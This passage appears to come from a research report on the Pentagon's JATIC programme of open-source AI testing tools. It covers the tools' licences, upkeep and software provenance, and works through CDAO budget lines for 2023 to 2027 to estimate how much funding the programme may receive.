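Several tools have changed their names or form since 2024. ARiA's "dataset analysis metrics library" is probably now called DataEval. The old Armory still exists as GARD-Armory, but a notice reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open source projects, directs new users to armory-library. Kitware used to offer a separate JATIC add-on for NRTK, which was last updated in April 2025, according to Kitware's *nrtk-jatic*. It now includes the connection to MAITE in the main NRTK package.

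Public maintenance records vary in detail. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* page, recorded in September 2025, shows no code changes since July 14, 2025. The *heart-library* package entry lists version 0.5.0 of IBM's tool but gives no release date.

| Tool | Developer | Latest known version or change | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAITE | MIT Lincoln Laboratory | 0.10.5, November 2026 | MIT |
| DataEval | ARiA | 1.2.1, November 2026 | MIT |
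| NRTK | Kitware | 1.1.0, date not given | Apache 2.0 |
| HEART | IBM | 0.5.0, date not given | MIT |
| armory-library | Two Six Technologies | Code change, July 2025 | MIT |
| checkmaite | OpenTeams | Code change, May 2026 | Apache 2.0 |

XAITK also uses the Apache licence, which replaced an older one in November 2024, according to Kitware's *XAITK Saliency*. Its contacts include a MITRE employee listed as "product owner", the person who normally sets a software team's priorities. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, therefore seems to help direct at least some of the suppliers' work.

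JATIC also grades its tools. Kitware reports that NRTK version 1.0.4 met the requirements of "JATIC Maturity Level I". That is some evidence of quality control, but Kitware does not explain the requirements in its notice.

### Open source and the cost of upkeep

The MIT and Apache licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the code with few conditions. If a supplier went out of business or raised its prices, CDAO could hire another company to continue from the same code. Suppliers already build on one another's work, which would have been much harder if each had sold CDAO a closed product. Armory and HEART both use ART, and checkmaite uses tools from ARiA and Kitware.

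Although Armory has an open licence, only Two Six staff can approve changes to it. Others can suggest changes or copy the code to start their own version, but Ecosyste.ms counted only five copies of armory-library in 2025, and a copy may contain no new work. A replacement supplier could legally continue the work but might need months to learn the code, so CDAO has reduced its legal dependence on individual companies more than its practical dependence.

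The tools also need maintenance as the software around them changes. According to DataEval's installation notes, mismatched versions of two common packages will install without an error and then crash. Each new version of those packages can create more maintenance work. Tools for simulating attacks also need updates because researchers keep inventing new attacks, so a long pause in Armory's development would matter more than one in, say, Gradient's.

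Military users also have to check where their copies come from. The Python Package Index, the public site that distributes most of these tools, does not audit them. The November releases of MAITE and DataEval include a signed record that links each file to its source, but NRTK 1.1.0 does not. The missing record isn't evidence of tampering. When CDAO published its 2024 list, government staff could also get the tools from JATIC's own server.

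Open source was still the better choice for JATIC, because closed software would also need upkeep and CDAO could have gotten it only from the original supplier. But the benefit depends on continued maintenance funding, and the recent releases do not prove that CDAO still provides it. DataEval's November 2026 release credits an agreement whose number dates it to fiscal year 2023, and developers often leave such credits in place after the money has run out.

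## What the budget documents show

The Pentagon's main research table and public summaries of its more detailed budget books list no separate amount for JATIC, so they don't show whether CDAO still pays for it. The table gives totals for the program elements that probably contain JATIC's money. In fiscal year 2025, Congress gave the smallest $9.3 million and the largest $383.0 million. The Pentagon rearranged these elements so thoroughly in 2026 that comparing the two years reveals almost nothing about testing.

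### How to read the documents

The Pentagon's comptroller, its chief financial officer, publishes a table called the R-1 with each budget request. The table covers research, development, test and evaluation. It normally has one row for each program element and gives amounts in thousands of dollars.

A fiscal year appears in a different column of the table as new editions come out. For 2025, the president's request is in the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2024), the amount Congress enacted is in the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025), and the actual amount is in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The R-1 measures authority to commit money, not cash that contractors received, and the actual amount is what the Pentagon recorded after later changes.

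Those changes can be large. Congress enacted $383.0 million for CDAO's biggest line in 2025, but the actual figure was $330.3 million. The Pentagon takes a percentage of most research lines during the year for small-business awards, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Some of the money may also have gone to a smaller CDAO line for military intelligence, which had no enacted amount for 2025 but ended the year with $10.3 million. The R-1 includes no explanation for the rest.

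Readers need the justification book to find anything smaller than a program element. The defence-wide research books for 2027 fill five volumes. The Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 5 of 5* (2026) lists the Office of the Secretary of Defense as a separate entry in its contents. CDAO's budget lines belong under that entry.

Congress also controls the money mainly at the level of the R-1. It used the R-1 to help define a "program, project, and activity" in its explanatory statement for the 2026 appropriations act, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee. The Pentagon then records a starting amount for each line, in documents such as the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026), and measures later transfers against it. Officials can move money more freely between projects within a line than from one line to another. CDAO could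 therefore double JATIC's budget, or end it, without changing any number in the R-1.

### Where JATIC is mentioned

The one known account of the budget that names JATIC is by Martin (2025), in *Breaking Down the DOD’s Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25*, an article on a government news site. Martin lists four kinds of JATIC work for fiscal year 2025:

- tools for testing and evaluating models across the department;
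- methods for attacking models, building on DARPA's GARD programme;
- "model cards", which are short documents describing a model and the data behind it;
- data repositories and shared vocabularies for defence uses.

Martin gives no amount for any of this, and wrongly expands JATIC as "Joint Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Center".

HigherGov also summarises the justification books. Its summaries of CDAO's lines for 2024, 2025 and 2026 describe work on AI testing but do not mention JATIC. That is weak evidence that the books omit it, because summaries of long budget documents leave out most programme names. Martin's article closely follows the same 2025 budget material, so the 2025 book probably does mention JATIC, and books for other years may too. There is no known published amount for JATIC in any year from 2023 to 2027.

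### Three CDAO lines, 2023 to 2027

The table below shows the amounts, in millions of dollars, for the three budget lines most likely to have paid for JATIC. The "Demonstration and validation" line appears in the R-1 as "Dem/Val".

| Fiscal year | Stage | Demonstration and validation (0604123D8Z) | Alpha-1 (0604133D8Z) | CDAO Activities (0606135D8Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Actual | 274.9 | 0 | 12.4 |
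| 2024 | Actual | 340.9 | 52.9 | 13.0 |
| 2025 | Enacted | 383.0 | 53.3 | 9.3 |
| 2025 | Actual | 330.3 | 48.5 | 8.9 |
| 2026 | Request | 9.2 | 582.6 | 0 |
| 2026 | Enacted, from two laws | 14.1 | 645.9 | 0 |
| 2027 | Request | 11.2 | 1,469.8 | 0 |

The 2023 figures come from HigherGov's copies of the budget, and all the others come from the R-1.

Congress provided money for 2026 through two laws. The annual appropriations act, approved on February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal year, gave Alpha-1 $395.9 million, about 10% less than the $441.8 million the president had requested from that act. The Pentagon planned to add $250.0 million from Public Law 119-21, the budget reconciliation law of July 2025, which would bring Alpha-1's total above the full request. The demonstration and validation line received $9.1 million from the annual act and $5.0 million from the reconciliation law.

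Alpha-1's 2027 request is similarly split between $969.8 million in discretionary money, which Congress provides through annual appropriations, and $500.0 million in mandatory money, which it provides through other laws. The Department of War (2026) asked for $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion budget as mandatory money. More than a third of Alpha-1's request depended on Congress agreeing to this unusual approach.

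#### The $615.2 million that Congress did not enact

One widely available figure for 2024 is wrong. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, in its edition for the 2025 budget, lists $615.2 million as the amount "enacted" for demonstration and validation in 2024. The previous year's edition lists the same number, to the nearest thousand dollars, as the amount requested.

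The March 2024 R-1 suggests how the mistake arose. Its middle column, which normally holds enacted amounts, holds the 2024 request. In a footnote, the Department of Defense explained that Congress had not yet passed a full-year appropriation when the department prepared the budget. HigherGov probably copied the column and gave it the usual label.

The actual figure for 2024 was $340.9 million, 45% below the request. The line grew by about a quarter that year and then dipped slightly, but the database shows it more than doubling and then falling sharply.

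The lower actual figure matters for JATIC because the 2024 request included testing work. HigherGov's summary mentions high-performance computing for AI test and evaluation, and tools to assess AI performance continuously. It is unclear how much of this work was funded. The actual figure does not show whether Congress provided far less than the president requested or the Pentagon later moved money out of the budget line.

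The database's forecasts are also unreliable. In the 2025 budget, the Pentagon expected to request $380.9 million for demonstration and validation in 2026, but a year later it requested $9.2 million.

The 2024 request for CDAO Activities was also higher than the actual amount, at $17.2 million compared with $13.0 million, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*.

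### What the $139.9 million covered

Martin reports that the Pentagon was "dedicating $139.9 million" to CDAO for fiscal year 2025. That cannot be the office's whole budget, because the request for demonstration and validation alone was $371.8 million, and Congress enacted $445.5 million for the three budget lines together.

The figure is most likely the request for AI/ML Scaffolding (ML stands for machine learning), one project inside the demonstration and validation line. HigherGov describes this project as infrastructure, tools and best practices to speed up the adoption of AI. Its summary mentions frameworks for testing AI, a reference architecture called DREAM, and shared development services called Alpha-1. Martin uses the project's name as a heading and covers both the testing frameworks and DREAM. Martin's article doesn't mention Advana, the large data platform funded from the same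 line, which also suggests that the figure covers only this project.

Neither source states the match explicitly, so it is an inference. Martin's article appeared on February 14, 2025, about a month before Congress settled that year's defence budget, so the figure was probably a request, and the money was less certain than "dedicating" implies.

If the inference is right, $139.9 million is a much tighter upper limit on JATIC's planned funding for 2025 than the line's total. But it's still far too high to serve as an estimate, because Martin lists eight other efforts under the same figure. One monitors models after deployment, and another, Smart Sensor, works on autonomous sensors and navigation without GPS. Hardware-related systems like Smart Sensor could easily cost more to build than Python libraries cost to maintain, and there is no reason to assume CDAO divided the money evenly.

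### Why Alpha-1 grew elevenfold

Alpha-1, which pays for some testing tools, had its funding go from $53.3 million enacted in 2025 to $582.6 million requested in 2026, almost eleven times as much. The budget does not show that the Pentagon sharply increased its spending on AI testing.

The line contains two projects, according to HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*. Project 081, Alpha-1 Development, funds services that many military organisations can share. Its planned work includes buying and labelling data, building the software pipelines that produce AI models, creating test and evaluation tools, and simulating AI and autonomous systems. It also supports responsible AI and computer vision, which was JATIC's original subject. Project 081 is the most natural fit for JATIC from 2026 onwards, but no document places JATIC there.

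Project 773, AI & Autonomy Enterprise Enablers, is a large part of the 2026 request. HigherGov describes it as "a significant realignment and expansion of activities", so it combines work moved from elsewhere with new work. Much of it has little to do with testing models:

- Frontier AI pays for trials of commercial generative AI with the companies that make it and with the military's combatant commands. It also supports buying such models for use across the department.
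- AI Theater Cloud pays for computing infrastructure and shared online workspaces. One supports operations in Ukraine, and another is for joint development with Australia and the United Kingdom under the AUKUS security pact.
- Other work covers data for autonomous systems, simulation and synthetic data.

HigherGov does not divide the $582.6 million between the two projects, so funding for testing tools might have risen, fallen or stayed the same in 2026. A generous guess is that some of the increase reached them, since a larger programme buying more AI has more to test. But access to commercial models or rented cloud computing could alone use a few hundred million dollars, with none of it reaching JATIC.

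#### Moved money and new money

While the Alpha-1 line rose, the other two fell steeply. Demonstration and validation went from $383.0 million enacted in 2025 to $14.1 million in 2026, and CDAO Activities fell from $9.3 million to zero.

The second fall is easier to interpret. The line had paid for CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including its toolkit, its templates for model cards and its work on testing AI for safety and performance. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* reports that the Pentagon was consolidating and realigning this funding. The zero for 2026 is therefore evidence that the Pentagon closed an account, but it does not by itself show that the work stopped. Alpha-1 is a likely destination for the money because Project 081 covers responsible AI.

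Realignment within CDAO cannot explain all of Alpha-1's growth, however. The other two lines together lost about $378 million between their 2025 and 2026 enacted totals, while Alpha-1 gained about $593 million. Even if all the money they lost had moved to Alpha-1, about $214 million must have come from elsewhere, and the reconciliation law alone supplied more than that.

It is also doubtful that all the money moved to Alpha-1. Some may have gone to another Department of War budget line, Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities (0608140D8Z), which had no actual funding in 2025, $387.2 million enacted in 2026 and $481.8 million requested for 2027. The 2026 amount is close to what the demonstration and validation line lost. The new line's name would also suit a successor, because the older line had funded Advana and other shared platforms. The R-1 does not identify the new line as CDAO's, however,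 so this is a plausible guess.

If the guess is right, most of the old line's money moved with the data platforms, and most of Alpha-1's increase came from new funding or from lines outside these three. The AI/ML Scaffolding project, which probably included JATIC in 2025, would then have been smaller than the parts of the old line that moved elsewhere. The project could have joined Alpha-1, stayed in the reduced demonstration and validation line, or ended.

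The Alpha-1 request for 2027 was about 28 times the amount enacted for 2025. Part of this increase reflects the larger request for research and development as a whole. The Pentagon sought $343.7 billion for 2027, 2.4 times the $143.3 billion in actual funding for 2025.

#### Other lines with "test" in their names

Budget lines outside CDAO are also a poor guide to JATIC's funding. Test & Evaluation Science & Technology grew from $304.6 million in 2025 to a request of $3.8 billion for 2027, while the separate account for operational testing fell from $348.7 million to a request of $112.4 million. No known document connects JATIC to either.

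Some of JATIC's costs may fall outside CDAO's budget lines, because the under secretary for research and engineering also supported MIT Lincoln Laboratory's work on MAITE. The R-1 has a line for the laboratory's research, worth $45.8 million in 2025, but it is unclear whether that line funded any of the work on MAITE.

### How large is one award?

Kitware's $2.2 million Phase II award gives a sense of scale. Alpha-1 had $53.3 million in enacted funding for 2025, the fiscal year in which Kitware announced the award:

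$2.2 million ÷ $53.3 million = 0.041, or about 4%.

The budget line that funded the award is not known, so this does not mean that the money came from Alpha-1 or that JATIC received 4% of Alpha-1's funding. The percentage depends heavily on which line a reader assumes.

| Line, 2025 enacted | Total | $2.2 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration and validation | $383.0 million | 0.6% |
| Alpha-1 | $53.3 million | 4.1% |
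| CDAO Activities | $9.3 million | 24% |

The demonstration and validation line is the most likely source of the award, because Martin's account suggests that JATIC was in that line's AI/ML Scaffolding project in the 2025 budget. The award would be 1.6% of the $139.9 million that probably belonged to the project. Alpha-1 is also possible, especially since the name referred both to a separate line and to services within AI/ML Scaffolding. CDAO Activities is the least likely, because the award would have taken nearly a quarter of a small line that also had to fund the Responsible AI Division.

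The budget year is also uncertain. Kitware announced the award in November 2024, before Congress had passed a full-year budget for 2025. Research money normally stays available for new commitments for two years, so CDAO could have used 2024 funds. Using them would barely change the result for Alpha-1, which had $52.9 million in 2024.

Later budgets show how hard it is to spot a programme of this size within a budget line. Congress gave Alpha-1 $45.9 million less in the 2026 appropriations act than the president had requested, a difference equal to about 21 awards like Kitware's. One such award would be 0.15% of the 2027 request. CDAO could fund several JATIC suppliers for a year, or drop them all, and the change would be smaller than the usual gap between the president's request and the amount Congress provides.
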